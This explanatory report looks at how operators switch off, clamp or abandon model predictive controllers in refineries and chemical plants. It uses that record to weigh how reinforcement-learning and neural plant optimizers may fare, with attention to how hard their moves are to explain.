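# What the record of operator switch-off in advanced process control predicts for reinforcement-learning plant optimizers

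## How plant optimizers work and how operators switch them off

Advanced process control (APC) is software that runs above the basic automatic controls of a refinery, chemical plant or power station and adjusts many of their settings together, usually to get more product or use less energy while keeping the unit within its limits. In practice, APC mostly means model predictive control (MPC). An MPC controller uses an explicit, usually linear model to predict how the plant will respond, and recomputes the best set of moves every minute or so. According to *Advanced Process Control for the Process Industry*, from the control-system maker Yokogawa, almost all major types of refinery and petrochemical unit now have APC, and some applications date from the 1980s.

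Plants that have a controller installed do not always run it. In *Switching off*, an article for fellow control engineers, Boder writes that operators have the final say on most sites. He shares the frustration of engineers who work hard on a controller and find it turned off some time later.

Vendors now sell a different kind of controller for the same units, the reinforcement-learning (RL) optimizer, which learns its rule for choosing moves by trial and error, usually on a simulator or a model fitted to plant data. The rule is normally a neural network, a mathematical function with many internal numbers that training adjusts until the outputs score well. "Neural optimizer" covers any plant optimizer whose model or decision rule is a neural network, with or without RL. Engineers find a neural optimizer's moves harder to explain than those of linear MPC. Whether this will change how soon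 or how often operators switch it off is an open question. It is also unclear whether a switch-off is a working safety check or an unnoticed failure of adoption.

### The layers of control

Engineers usually draw plant control as a stack. *Understand Advanced Process Control* (American Institute of Chemical Engineers, 2016) describes four tiers, from bottom to top: field devices such as sensors and valves, regulatory control, advanced process control (APC), and production control across the whole site.

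A distillation column shows what each tier does. King (2016) works through a column that separates propane from butane in *Process Control*, a textbook for practising engineers. Steam boils the liquid at the bottom in a vessel called the reboiler. Vapour rises and condenses at the top, where some of the liquid leaves as propane and the rest runs back down the column as reflux. Butane leaves at the bottom.

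One basic loop holds the reflux flow at a target value, its setpoint, and another does the same for the steam. Most such loops use a formula called PID (proportional-integral-derivative), which adjusts a valve according to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing. The loops run in the distributed control system (DCS), the network of industrial computers that also feeds the operator's screens.

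The two loops operate independently, although on this column reflux and steam each affect both products. In King's figures, one more unit of reflux cuts the butane in the propane product by 0.96 percentage points but raises the propane in the butane product by 0.81. One more unit of steam raises the butane in the propane product by 4.17 points and cuts the propane in the butane product by 5.32. An MPC controller includes all four effects in its model and moves both setpoints together. Reflux and steam are its manipulated variables (MVs), which it may move. The two impurities are its controlled variables (CVs), which it must hold at a target or within limits.

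Economic optimization, also called real-time optimization, sits above MPC. It uses prices and a steady-state model of the plant to find the most profitable operating point, then passes targets down. The boundary is blurred because most MPC packages include a small economic optimizer. Control Engineering's *Advanced process control and real-time optimization* gives time scales of less than a second for the lowest functions and days to months for the highest. It classes measurement, safety protection and regulatory control as required in every process plant, and everything from MPC upward as optional but profitable. Operators can therefore switch MPC off and the column will still run, though less well.

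Turning MPC off leaves alarms, trips and interlocks in place. *Control systems*, guidance from Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), distinguishes trips, which detect that the plant has left its safe operating limits and bring it to a safe state, from interlocks, which block hazardous actions by either the operator or the control system. Both should be independent enough of the control system that a fault on either side does not disable the other. According to ABB's *Essentials of Safety Instrumented Systems*, an alarm usually alerts the operator first, and the safety system takes over automatically if the operator cannot fix the problem. HSE assumes that even in a well-designed system, a person fails to respond correctly about one time in ten. A trip does not respond to a poor control move that keeps the plant within its safe limits, so the operator has to notice it.

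### Where a learned optimizer sits

An RL optimizer can write either to the plant's existing APC or directly to the DCS. In the first arrangement, the MPC controller stays in place and receives new targets from the optimizer. In the second, the optimizer does MPC's job and sends setpoints straight to the basic loops. Allison Buenemann of Imubit, which sells such systems, writes in *What the AFPM white paper says about adopting AI-based APC* that the company's controller can work either way and that operators can take over at any time.

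Distillation columns have also served as test cases. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (2020) describes a simulated column on which an RL controller chooses the boil-up and reflux rates itself. An account in PTQ (2025), a refining trade journal, describes a real column at the Big West refinery that was undersized and often flooded, meaning that liquid backed up inside it and spoiled the separation. The refinery and Imubit built a closed-loop optimizer that adjusts two variables, the reboiler duty and the temperature at the reflux return.

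The effect of switching off an optimizer depends on where it writes its outputs. If it only writes targets to an MPC controller, that controller keeps running and the plant loses the economic optimization above it. If it writes directly to the DCS, the operator goes back to running the plant with basic control loops, unless the site has kept an MPC controller in reserve.

### Running on, and running in name only

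Software can run in closed loop, where it writes its moves to the plant, or in advisory mode, where a person reads the proposed moves and decides whether to enter them. New controllers normally go through both modes. Control Engineering describes a commissioning sequence in which engineers test the controller without letting it act, then run it in advisory mode, and only then switch it to closed loop.

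Once in closed loop, an MPC controller works between high and low limits on every MV and CV, and the operator can usually change those limits. Tightening one can remove much of the controller's benefit while leaving it switched on, as King's column shows. Suppose each product may contain up to 5% of the other. The column meets both specifications exactly with reflux at 56.5 and steam at 14, in his flow units, and steam cannot go above 16. If the price of butane exceeds that of propane by more than about 0.83 of the price of a unit of steam, it is profitable to raise steam to 16 and reflux to 69.7, which yields 2.4 more units of butane. If an operator then sets a high limit of 60 on reflux, steam settles at 14.5 and 1.6 of those 2.4 units are lost.

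Operators clamp a controller by narrowing its limits until it can hardly move. Boder went to a refinery to find out why an optimizer had stayed off for so long, and found that operators had over time clamped nearly all the controllers beneath it, leaving it nothing to adjust. He calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

Operators can also drop a single variable, often just because an instrument is faulty. If they drop reflux, they set it by hand while the controller keeps adjusting the steam and treats reflux as an outside disturbance. If they drop a CV, the controller ignores its limits. Yokogawa considers the ability to run with some variables missing, which it calls "crippled mode", one of MPC's strengths.

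Operators can also switch off the whole controller. Boder finds that they tend to do this when something goes wrong and do not always take the trouble to isolate the faulty part, which is one reason large controllers are off more than small ones. A milder step is to return the software to advisory mode, where it still calculates but a person decides. Oil & Gas Journal's *Best practices improve control system performance* describes controllers that go through several cycles of shut-off and recommissioning, and others that plants abandon altogether because they are too troublesome to maintain.

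A controller can leave closed loop without an operator deciding to switch it off. Fallback is the automatic return to a simpler controller when the plant crosses a preset limit. MPC has a similar mechanism, triggered by the loss of a variable. Engineers can mark an MV as critical, and if it drops out, the whole controller disables itself. King gives an example where this is necessary, in which the MPC controller adjusts the steam through a temperature loop in the column. With that loop running, each extra unit of reflux lowers the propane in the bottom product by 0.006 points, but with the loop in manual, it raises the propane by 0.81 points. Because the sign changes, a controller that kept using the old model could push the wrong way. A log that records only "off" would not show whether the controller disabled itself or an operator switched it off.

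The usual measure of use is the service factor, the share of available time that a controller is switched on. It captures some forms of switch-off much better than others.

| Form of switch-off | What an on/off service factor records |
| --- | --- |
| Turning the whole controller off | Lost time, in full |
| Dropping a variable | Nothing, unless the variable is critical |
| Clamping limits | Nothing |
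| Returning to advisory mode | Depends on whether the site counts software that is running or software that is writing to the plant |
| Abandoning the controller | Zero, until the site stops listing the controller, and then nothing |

King warns that a controller can show a service factor of 100% even when it is unable to make any change. He suggests a stricter version based on the proportion of MVs that are not against a limit, with more weight on the MVs that matter most economically. Valmet's *Measuring multivariable controller performance*, from another supplier of control systems, also finds that time in service alone is of limited use. Two sites can report the same time in service when one has a working optimizer and the other has a clamped one, so any comparison of linear and learned controllers based on that figure has the same problem.

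### Three predictions

One prediction is that operators will switch RL optimizers off faster than MPC because RL optimizers are more opaque, meaning that an operator or engineer is less able to reconstruct why the controller made a given move. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) identifies interpretability as a common challenge for purely data-driven methods across the process industries. Linear MPC is already hard to follow. Yokogawa calls the technology intuitive but concedes that operators may be unable to understand a large controller's behaviour. King writes that it is often difficult to work out why a large controller has adopted a particular strategy, and that operators may respond by disabling it or tightening its limits. If operators do this when an engineer can read the model's coefficients, they should be more likely to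 do it when the controller uses a neural network. Vendors accept at least part of this argument. Buenemann says a black-box model will never be enough for plant staff, and presents explanation tools as the remedy.

The opposite prediction is that learned optimizers will stay on longer because they control better and leave the operator less to do. In *AI optimisation in closed-loop control*, Tan (2026) argues that linear models cannot capture effects such as catalyst ageing and long-term fouling, while a model trained on years of plant history can. Tan works for Imubit and has an interest in the answer, but independent practitioners make some of the same points. Boder lists poor performance in nonlinear regions among the reasons for switch-off, and expects operators to turn off any controller that does not make their life easier. According to the trade-journal account, operators at Big West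 had been adjusting the column frequently because they could not predict when it would flood. Operators would have some tolerance for a controller that took over those adjustments, even if they could not explain how it worked.

A third view is that the type of controller makes little difference, because upkeep and organization determine whether operators keep it on. Models drift as equipment and feed change, somebody has to retune them, and new operators arrive who missed the training. Boder says that many of the causes of switch-off he lists result from lack of maintenance. Kellie Hickey, an implementation engineer at Imubit, says in PTQ (2025) that the long-term success of learned optimizers depends on a dedicated person at the plant who is responsible for the system, and on operators who have proper training and someone knowledgeable to ask. On this view, operators at a neglected site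 will switch off an RL optimizer just as they did the MPC controller before it.

These can all be partly true. For example, opacity might increase switch-offs in the first months, good performance might reduce them once operators are used to the system, and upkeep might determine the rate after that. An average over the whole period could then show no difference.

### Two readings of a switch-off

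If the operator on King's column sees reflux climbing, cannot tell why, and switches the controller off, this can be read as a safety check. The operator knows things that are not in the model, such as a pump under repair or an unreliable sensor, and can step in well before a trip would. Boder compares MPC to cruise control, which holds a steady speed on a clear motorway better than a driver can, but which the driver still turns off in a traffic jam. The traffic jam corresponds to a major disturbance or a shutdown at the plant.

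The other reading is that adoption has failed. The controller was right to raise reflux, the operator did not understand the move, and the plant lost money. King interprets it this way when operators disable or constrain a controller that has nothing wrong with it. The loss can also last. King finds that operators often tighten limits for a good temporary reason and rarely relax them until an engineer intervenes. If operators clamp the controller instead of switching it off, the service factor does not show the loss.

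Most sites let operators change limits and drop non-critical variables freely, but Boder describes a few that have restricted them to little more than turning the controller on or off. Operators at those sites cannot clamp the controller, so they have to switch it off when they object to what it is doing, which forces the engineers to deal with the problem properly. He adds that the restriction leaves good operators less room to be creative.

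## What surveys and practitioners report about linear predictive controllers

The base rate for a forecast about learned optimizers is how much of the time operators keep linear controllers switched off and how long the controllers last. Public figures are scarce and most are old. In an Oil & Gas Journal article of October 2006, David Shook gives two averages for uptime, or service factor. APC was on 86% of the time in a survey that Shell had reported, and 77% in a study of ethylene plants by Solomon, a benchmarking firm. Shook took both from a 2002 article by den Bakker, Seppala and Snoeren, so the data are at least 24 years old. He does not say how many plants or controllers either average covers.

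A controller that is available all year and runs 86% of the time is off for about 51 days. At 77%, it is off for about 84 days, which could be one long shutdown of the controller or about a thousand switch-offs of two hours each. An average of 77% could also mean that 77% of the controllers ran all the time and the rest never ran.

Some in the industry already considered such figures low. In *The future of advanced process control promises more benefits and sustained value* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2003), William Canney of the software company AspenTech writes that early designers aimed to keep controllers in service 70–80% of the time, but that users had come to expect nearly 100%.

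Citing a 2003 conference paper by Treiber, Sattelmaier and Starling, Shook also reports that MPC and real-time optimization applications commonly lose half their original value within three years, and that within five years the site often starts a new project much like the first. "Commonly" is weaker than an average over a known group of plants. The claim is also about value, and a controller can lose half its value without ever being switched off.

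The most alarming figure comes from Mayo, Rhinehart and Madihally, who write in Control Global's *Plan ahead for APC maintenance* (2020) that about 65% of projects go off in the second and third years where owners do not regularly maintain the models. They cite a 2008 report by the consultancy ARC Advisory Group, a private communication from 2018, and Shook's article. Shook does not give the 65% figure, but it equals the sum of his two failure groups. He writes that 25% of applications fail within months of commissioning, and 40% fail within about three years because they have inadequate support and no monitoring. Another 25% continue with reduced benefits, and the remaining 10%, which have online monitoring, deliver increased benefits. Shook gives no source for these shares, and he was chief technical officer of Matrikon, which sold monitoring software.

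If the 65% is that sum, its meaning has changed, because Shook's shares cover all applications and the 2020 article applies the figure only to those without regular maintenance. Shook wrote "fail", which need not mean that anyone switched the controller off, and he put more than a third of the failures in the first months. Madihally, Rhinehart and Mayo (2020), in *Advanced Process Control Optimum Maintenance*, use a looser version, in which over half of installations after 18 to 24 months are either gone or perform no better than the plant did without them. That would include controllers that are still on but provide no benefit. Neglected controllers often seem to stop being useful within two or three years, but 65% can't be treated as a measured switch-off rate.

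Publications from 2025 and 2026 repeat the complaint without a new count. Fitzsimmons and James (2025), in *From complexity to control*, write that refiners often underuse APC or turn it off when it drifts away from the real plant. They work for KBC, a Yokogawa company that sells a remedy for this problem. McKinsey's undated article *The potential of advanced process controls in energy and materials* reports that in some cases, companies have activated or optimized less than 10% of their installed APC. "Activated or optimized" is ambiguous, since a controller can run for years without anyone optimizing it. Solomon has newer data from a study of process control systems, which according to its *PCS Study Value and Participation Grow with Client and Partner Feedback* began in 2016 with 17 sites of one company and had expanded by 2021. The public summary lists savings for participants but no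 APC uptime.

### How a controller can be on and do nothing

A fully clamped controller still reads the plant and solves for the best moves each minute, but its limits allow no change, so it writes the same settings back and is logged as in service. In Control Engineering's *Understanding the critical role of metrics for advanced process controls*, Allan Kern says applications commonly stay on while performing badly. Kern is a consultant who has patented an alternative to model-based control, but people who sell MPC tools agree with him on this point.

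In *Monitoring, best practices maintain APC applications* (Oil & Gas Journal, 2008), Patwardhan and McIntyre of Matrikon propose a measure called effective utilization, which estimates how much freedom the controller's manipulated variables have left. This catches clamping, but an optimizer is supposed to push variables to their limits. On King's column, the most profitable point had steam at its maximum of 16, which a simple count of free variables would show as lost freedom. Someone has to check whether a limit comes from the equipment or from an operator. Even when an operator set it, the reason may be unclear, because Patwardhan and McIntyre find that operators tighten limits both when a controller performs poorly and when they lack training.

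Kern prefers to measure how much the MVs move because, he argues, their movement shows what the controller contributed, while CVs respond to many other things as well. A clamped controller would score close to zero, but a badly tuned one that swings its valves back and forth would score well, so a high score shows that a controller is active but not that it helps. Kern also suggests counting operator interventions per hour, such as changes of setpoint or mode at the console. This is probably the most useful of these measures for predicting switch-offs, because it counts what operators do.

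At the refinery Boder visited, clamping the controllers' limits led to a switch-off of the optimizer above them. The unit was a fluidised catalytic cracker, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products over a hot powdered catalyst. One optimizer sat above separate controllers for the reactor, the regenerator that restores the catalyst, and a series of distillation columns. Boder found clamps on most of the limits on flows, temperatures and pressures, and on many of the limits on CVs, such as product analyses and the pressure differences used to warn of flooding.

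If the controllers under the optimizer were still on, an on/off log would have made it look as if only the optimizer had failed, even though the tight limits were on the controllers. An RL optimizer that sends targets to existing MPC controllers would be bound by the same limits, so the refinery could have switched to a neural optimizer and gained nothing until someone widened them.

### Which causes of switch-off would carry over

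Boder bases his list of causes on 39 years of work in the process industries, but he does not count how often each one occurs. Other practitioners give overlapping lists. Emerson's *Embedded APC tools reduce costs of technology*, for example, includes outdated software, unbudgeted maintenance, and operators who do not understand what the controller is doing. The table sorts the main causes by what an RL optimizer would probably change. These predictions are based on how the controllers work, and the last column would be different for a badly built RL optimizer.

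| Cause of switch-off | Likely effect of using an RL optimizer |
| --- | --- |
| Faulty instruments or poor estimates of product quality | Little change |
| A constraint that matters to operators is missing | Little change |
| A shift missed the training | Little change |
| The controller pursues the wrong economic objective | Little change |
| Nobody maintains the controller | Little change |
| Operators prefer to run the unit by hand | Little change |
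| The process is nonlinear | Fewer switch-offs |
| The controller makes the operator's job harder | Fewer switch-offs, if control improves |
| Operators do not understand the moves | Probably more switch-offs |
| Site engineers cannot repair the model | Longer switch-offs |
| A fault leads operators to turn off a large controller whole | More switch-offs, unless the optimizer is small |

Six of the eleven rows show little change. The share of switch-offs that would carry over may differ from six-elevenths, because one row could account for most of the lost hours at a given plant.

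#### Causes that stay the same

Every controller depends on the plant's instruments, so a bad sensor will cause errors in a neural network as well as in a linear model. Missing constraints also affect both. Boder advises engineers to ask several shift operators, before building a controller, which variables they watch and what they do when one approaches a limit. The developer of an RL optimizer needs the same information. If the training objective leaves out a pressure that operators care about, training won't reward the optimizer for keeping it within limits, and operators will have good reason to intervene.

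Shook gives an example of an economic objective that goes out of date. When a plant can sell everything it makes, engineers tune its controller for maximum throughput. When demand falls, the aim becomes lower operating cost. The best operating point is then at different limits, and different MVs are free to move. Because MVs at their limits effectively drop out of the calculation, the controller can behave quite differently than it did in testing. An optimizer trained only on data from high-demand years would also need reworking.

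Maintenance depends more on budgets than on algorithms. Ford (2009), in *APC — Productivity Tool or Shelfware?*, observes that companies buy MPC as a capital project and rarely consider budgeting for its annual upkeep. A local engineer may get the job on top of several others and then move on. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* (2013) describes a later stage, in which the area engineers are too busy to check usage and eventually nobody at the plant remembers the controls exist. A neural network bought under the same arrangement would end up neglected in the same way.

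Some decline in controller performance is normal even at a well-run plant. Retesting a process and refitting its model costs money, and engineers gain little by doing it while the controller is still working well. Madihally and colleagues calculate a recalibration interval that balances this cost against the benefit lost by waiting. A site that follows their method accepts some loss between recalibrations.

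#### Causes that learned control may ease

In a linear model, a given move always has the same effect. If the real effect changes with operating conditions, the controller's moves will be too large under some conditions and too small under others. A learned optimizer can represent these changes directly, which is the best reason to expect operators to leave it on for longer.

The size of this advantage depends on how well plants already handle nonlinearity. *Model Predictive Control in Industry*, a 2015 survey by Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues, finds that nonlinearity often does little harm to a linear controller. Where it does cause problems, engineers can divide the operating range into regions and give each its own model. Paper mills, for example, group paper grades of similar weight and switch models when the machine changes group. An RL optimizer would therefore reduce switch-offs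 mainly on units where these methods fail or take too much effort.

Vendors have made similar promises before. Canney predicted in Oil & Gas Journal that better monitoring and more robust, adaptive control would stop operators from turning off APC applications when strategy or conditions changed. Twenty-two years later, Fitzsimmons and James described switch-off as a familiar problem and offered AI-based recalibration as the answer. *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers* (2026) presents a method to detect and respond to degraded performance, tested on a simulated district heating network. Canney's failed forecast is some reason to doubt that better models alone will be enough.

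#### Causes that learned control may worsen

Operators can object to a linear controller that is doing what it should. Forbes and colleagues give an example from a paper machine, where steam pressure in two dryer sections controls the moisture of the paper at two points. A disturbance leaves the paper too wet at both. With two separate loops, moisture returns to target at the first point but stays too high at the second, where steam pressure has reached its limit. A model predictive controller dries the paper below target at the first point so that moisture at the second can come closer to target. This looks like an overreaction to an operator used to separate loops.

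That example has two MVs and two CVs. Patwardhan and McIntyre show the model for a crude oil column with 40 MVs and 94 CVs, which allows 3,760 MV-CV pairs. Forbes and colleagues warn that an operator may turn MPC off whenever its actions are hard to understand, possibly for the rest of the shift. They recommend displaying the controller's predictions and active limits, which MPC already calculates. An RL optimizer may not produce equivalent predictions.

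Brian Ashcraft, an engineering specialist at Dow, says in Chemical Processing's 2026 report *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* that when nobody can explain a recommendation, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator has to keep the plant safe and running. He was speaking about AI advisers for process control, which recommend actions to a person, but that reason would apply at least as strongly to a closed-loop optimizer.

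Lack of understanding can also lead an operator to leave a controller on. Forbes and colleagues warn that operators may hand over all responsibility to the MPC and blame it for whatever goes wrong. Dave Strobhar, a human-factors engineer, told Chemical Processing about an operator whose feed rate had dropped and who could say only that the APC had done it. Shook, by contrast, expects operators to quickly adjust or shut off any controller that pushes towards limits they find illogical. A more opaque controller could therefore be switched off more often at one plant and used with less question at another.

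Operator training seems to improve controller use. Saudi Aramco runs more than 100 MPC controllers at 20 facilities, and the members of Forbes's team who work there report clearly better use at sites where operators attend basic MPC training and talk regularly with engineers, though they give no figures. These sites may also maintain their controllers better, which could explain some of the difference.

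Repairing a controller's model is a separate problem from understanding it. Many MPC engineers describe the effect of each manipulated variable on each controlled variable with three numbers: how far the controlled variable eventually moves, how quickly it gets there, and how long it takes to start moving. According to Forbes and colleagues, someone who is not a control expert can check these numbers against experience and correct them by hand. For a larger revision, software can retest the plant with the controller running. One such test, on a catalytic reformer at a Saudi Aramco refinery, moved seven inputs at once and took about four days.

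A neural network spreads what it has learned over many internal weights, so an engineer usually cannot correct one relationship in the same way and has to retrain the network. A vendor conceded in a 2025 PTQ article that far fewer people understand deep neural networks than linear models. Operators might turn a neural-network optimizer off no more often than MPC, yet it could still spend more hours off because each repair takes longer. A vendor that monitors the optimizer remotely and has staff ready to retrain it could avoid this delay, and might even make repairs faster than an overworked site engineer.

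Turning off a larger MPC controller takes more of the plant out of MPC. When a plant has several small controllers, operators can turn off one and keep the others. A large controller can drop a variable and solve the problem again with the rest, so Ford's complaint that it is either on or off is too strong as a general statement. Ford contrasts it with older layered schemes, which lost only their top layer when something failed. Forbes and colleagues warn that when a large controller drops a variable, the rest may move unexpectedly, which gives operators another reason to turn off the whole controller.

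An RL optimizer may handle a missing variable less well than a linear predictive controller does. It takes a fixed set of inputs, and unless its developers trained it to work without one of them, the safe response is to hand over to a simpler controller. This is less of a problem for a small optimizer like the one at Big West, which adjusts only two variables, because operators lose little by turning off the whole optimizer instead of one variable.

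### How far the record supports a forecast

The practitioner accounts agree well enough to support the prediction that plants which neglect upkeep and training will probably stop using an RL optimizer properly within a few years. The record is a much weaker basis for estimating how often this will happen.

The main difficulty is knowing which controllers the figures include. If abandoned controllers count as zero, an average uptime of 77% means at most 23% of controllers are permanently off, far below 65%. The plants in the Shell and Solomon studies may have had much better maintenance, or they may have stopped listing controllers they no longer used. A company that installs 100 controllers, abandons 65 and runs the other 35 for 86% of the time can report an uptime of 86%, although the average across all 100 is 30%.

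Uptime also depends on how a site defines available time. A controller that runs for 7,000 of the 8,760 hours in a year has an uptime of 80%. If the site excludes 760 hours when the unit was down or upset, the same controller's uptime is 87.5%. This choice could explain the difference between the Shell and Solomon averages, or a difference between an MPC controller and the RL optimizer that replaces it.

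Much of the other evidence comes from people with a stake in the answer. *Support Practices for Advanced Process Control Part 1* (2010) describes a survey of ethylene producers in which the engineer who maintains a plant's APC also reports how well it performs. That engineer knows the system best but has reasons to present it favourably. Consultants who revive old controllers and vendors of monitoring software, by contrast, benefit when the problem looks large. Users can be more candid about difficulties. Forbes and colleagues cite a 2010 survey in Japan in which 33% of MPC users named dealing with deteriorating performance as a major problem, but that percentage cannot be converted into how long or how often controllers were switched off.

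None of the published averages separates justified switch-offs from unjustified ones, although practitioners describe both. *Reliability Monitoring for Advanced Process Control Implementations* mentions plants that disabled APC after wrongly blaming it for an incident. Strobhar describes an operator who was right to intervene. A belt had broken on a cooling fan, and the operator realised that the APC would react to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the model to hold the feed steady, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. He left the controller on, so his intervention would not appear in an on/off log.

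Other cases are hard to classify even when the details are known. At a North American pulp and paper mill that McKinsey describes, most operators had little faith in the critical controllers and ran the mill by hand. Throughput rose by 15% after a 12-week programme of operator education, calibration and better setpoints, so manual operation had apparently been limiting it. But the review also found that some critical sensors had never been calibrated, which made certain controllers useless, and the operators had been right to distrust those.

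## Why a learned controller's moves are harder to explain

An engineer can usually find out why a linear MPC controller cut the steam, because the move is the solution to a set of equations whose coefficients are on file. With a learned controller, the engineer may have some or none of this information, depending on the design.

### How linear MPC picks a move

In each cycle, an MPC controller predicts where every CV will go if the MVs stay where they are. It compares those predictions with the targets and limits, calculates the moves that best correct the differences, and makes only the first move before the next cycle begins.

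The predictions depend on gains. A gain is how much a CV eventually changes when an MV moves by one unit. The example here is a distillation column with invented figures. Its MVs are steam and reflux. Its CVs are the impurity in the bottom product and the pressure drop across the column, which rises as the column approaches flooding.

- Impurity change = -0.5 × steam change + 0.2 × reflux change
- Pressure-drop change = 0.4 × steam change + 0.3 × reflux change

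The four coefficients make up the gain matrix. Suppose the controller predicts that the pressure drop will be one unit too high and that impurity will be on target. It must then lower the pressure drop by one unit without changing impurity, which requires a steam change 0.4 times the reflux change. Substituting this into the second equation gives 0.46 × reflux change = -1, so reflux changes by -2.17 and steam by -0.87.

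An operator who asks why the steam moved at all can find the reason in the equations. Cutting reflux by 2.17 alone would have lowered the pressure drop by only 0.65 and made the product purer than it needed to be. Cutting steam by 0.87 as well lowers the pressure drop by the other 0.35 and brings the impurity back to target.

But if reflux can fall by only 1.5 before it reaches its low limit, no pair of moves satisfies both equations. If the controller holds the impurity constant, steam falls by 0.6 and the pressure drop by 0.69. If it makes the full cut in pressure drop, steam falls by 1.38 and impurity rises by 0.39. Engineers settle such conflicts in advance by ranking the CVs or giving them weights.

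A real controller solves this problem over many future time steps and usually adds a penalty for large moves, so nobody solves it by hand. But an engineer with the logged predictions, limits and weights can solve it again with one limit relaxed. If the move changes, that limit was part of the reason for it.

### The same problem with a different answer

Suppose that at a higher feed rate, the effect of reflux on impurity falls from 0.2 to 0.05. The correct response to the same one-unit excess in pressure drop is now -0.29 for steam and -2.94 for reflux. A nonlinear controller that has learned both gains will cut steam by 0.87 on one day and 0.29 on another, so the operator sees different moves for what looks like the same problem.

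A linear controller has one gain matrix, so its first move at the higher feed rate is the same as in the first answer and is easy to reconstruct. The move lowers the pressure drop by 1 as planned, but it also raises impurity by 0.33. Feedback then corrects this error. If the column settles after each correction, the impurity error shrinks from 0.33 to 0.09 to 0.02, and the controller still ends up close to -0.29 and -2.94.

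An operator could find either the linear or the nonlinear answer stranger, depending on experience. Someone who has run the column for years may already know that reflux does little for purity at high feed rates, and so may find the nonlinear answer more natural. A newer operator who has learned one pattern from the linear controller will not.

Real gains can vary by much more than this. In *Deep Learning Optimization to Improve Refinery Operations*, Linares and Spinner simulate a heat-producing reactor in which the effect of feed on a by-product varies more than tenfold with operating conditions. They work for oPRO.ai, which sells neural optimizers, and chose an example that suits their product. A gain can also change sign, as in Buenemann's example of a catalytic cracker that moves from under-cracking to over-cracking. Cracking harder makes more gasoline up to a point, beyond which the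 gasoline itself breaks down into gas. A controller maximizing gasoline should therefore crack harder before that point and more gently past it, and an operator who doesn't know which side the unit is on will see the controller reverse its moves.

### Searching a neural model for the best move

Some learned controllers still choose their moves by comparing predictions, as MPC does. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru et al., 2022) describes BCOOLER, which DeepMind and Google, working with the equipment maker Trane, ran on the cooling plants of two large sites. Every five minutes, BCOOLER reads 50 measurements and follows a four-step procedure to pick new values for up to 12 settings, such as water temperatures and pump flows.

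1. The software generates up to about 100,000 combinations of settings, all of which obey 59 fixed rules about permitted actions.
2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use that would follow each combination over the next 15 minutes, along with the highest or lowest value of each measurement that has a limit. There are 24 such limits.
3. The software discards any combination that the networks predict will break a limit. It adds a safety margin equal to one standard deviation of the ten predictions, so the margin is wider where the networks disagree.
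4. From what remains, it normally takes the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a similar penalty for disagreement.

If someone asks why BCOOLER did not run a pump more slowly, an engineer can put that option through the networks and see whether they predict it would have used more energy or broken a limit. But the engineer can't easily explain why the networks made that prediction. In the column example, each predicted change was a gain multiplied by a move, whereas here it comes from 62 inputs that pass through layers of 128 units in each of ten networks.

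BCOOLER made some of its moves to collect varied training data, a reason operators may not like. In 5% of cases, or about 14 times a day, it chose at random, favoring options that looked promising but uncertain. The team also retrained the networks every day, so the same readings could produce different moves on Monday and Tuesday.

Other moves look like mistakes but aren't. Luo and colleagues describe a plant where the supply water had an upper limit of 45°F and BCOOLER could set a chiller to 47°F. The chiller's sensor read 2°F higher than the supply sensor, so a setting of 47°F produced supply water at 45°F. An operator who compared the setting with the limit would have had good reason to intervene, but would have been wrong to do so. The explanation was simple once someone had plotted one sensor's readings against the other's.

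oPRO.ai's optimizer also searches a neural plant model, with a genetic algorithm that keeps and recombines the best candidates over many rounds. Linares and Spinner concede that the underlying model "appears as a black box to the operator". A search of this kind normally involves chance, so it may return slightly different moves for the same readings unless the developer fixes the random numbers.

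### A network trained to make the move directly

Imubit's controller searches for good moves during training, before it runs the plant. One neural network, the predictor, learns how the unit behaves from plant history. According to Tan, it takes in one to two hours of continuous history before it predicts forward. Reinforcement learning then trains a second network, the controller, over millions of simulated runs on the predictor. Imubit's *AI Process Optimization for Refineries* describes how the controller network, once in operation, turns current readings into new setpoints every 2 to 10 minutes.

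A rule like this, which maps the state of the plant to a move, is called a policy. For the column above, it would take in the feed rate, impurity, pressure drop and current settings, and return -0.29 and -2.94. An engineer could not look up the gain of 0.05 in the policy. There would also be no list of rejected alternatives, because a policy network computes its move without comparing alternatives.

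Engineers can still use the predictor to simulate what a move will do, which is an advantage over having only a policy. But a predicted outcome doesn't explain why the controller chose that move over another. Imubit also claims that training gives the controller an intuition that compensates for gaps in the process model. If so, the controller will sometimes make a move that doesn't score best on the predictor. An engineer who simulates a better-scoring alternative can't tell whether the controller's move was sensibly cautious or the result of bad training.

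Parts of the system are still ordinary, readable logic. Separate code prevents Imubit's controller from writing a setpoint outside an MV's limits, and the controller disengages if any variable the model was trained on has a bad signal. If the model was trained so that operators can drop a variable, that variable's readings still feed the predictions, so dropping a suspect reading does not remove all of its influence.

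A policy can also choose a move for its effect weeks later. Tan's article in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) describes a reactor whose catalyst wears out over about a year. The controller ran the reactor hard while the catalyst was fresh and more gently later, to extend the catalyst's life. Late in the cycle, an operator would see the controller give up yield that the reactor could still produce that day. On a screen that showed only the next few hours, this would look like poor control.

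Luo and colleagues decided against a policy network for BCOOLER because they found it difficult to build one whose outputs would satisfy so many interdependent limits. The search they chose instead also made BCOOLER's moves easier to explain, though explanation had little to do with their choice.

### A policy with no prediction to show

The hardest design to explain is a learned policy that runs without displaying any prediction. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues explain in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) that RL can find a nearly optimal policy by sampling, without a complete mathematical description of the process. Developers who do this may have a simulator for training but nothing that forecasts the plant's behavior while the controller runs.

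Limits are harder to trace in such a policy as well. In MPC, a limit is a condition on the solution, and an engineer can list which limits were active at 14:05. RL developers often teach limits through penalties during training, which spreads each limit's influence across the network's weights. Bloor and colleagues note that the usual framework for constrained RL satisfies constraints only on average, which they consider insufficient for most engineering systems. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) calls hard constraints a major challenge in process control. It applies RL to operating recipes, which people can read, to make control more interpretable.

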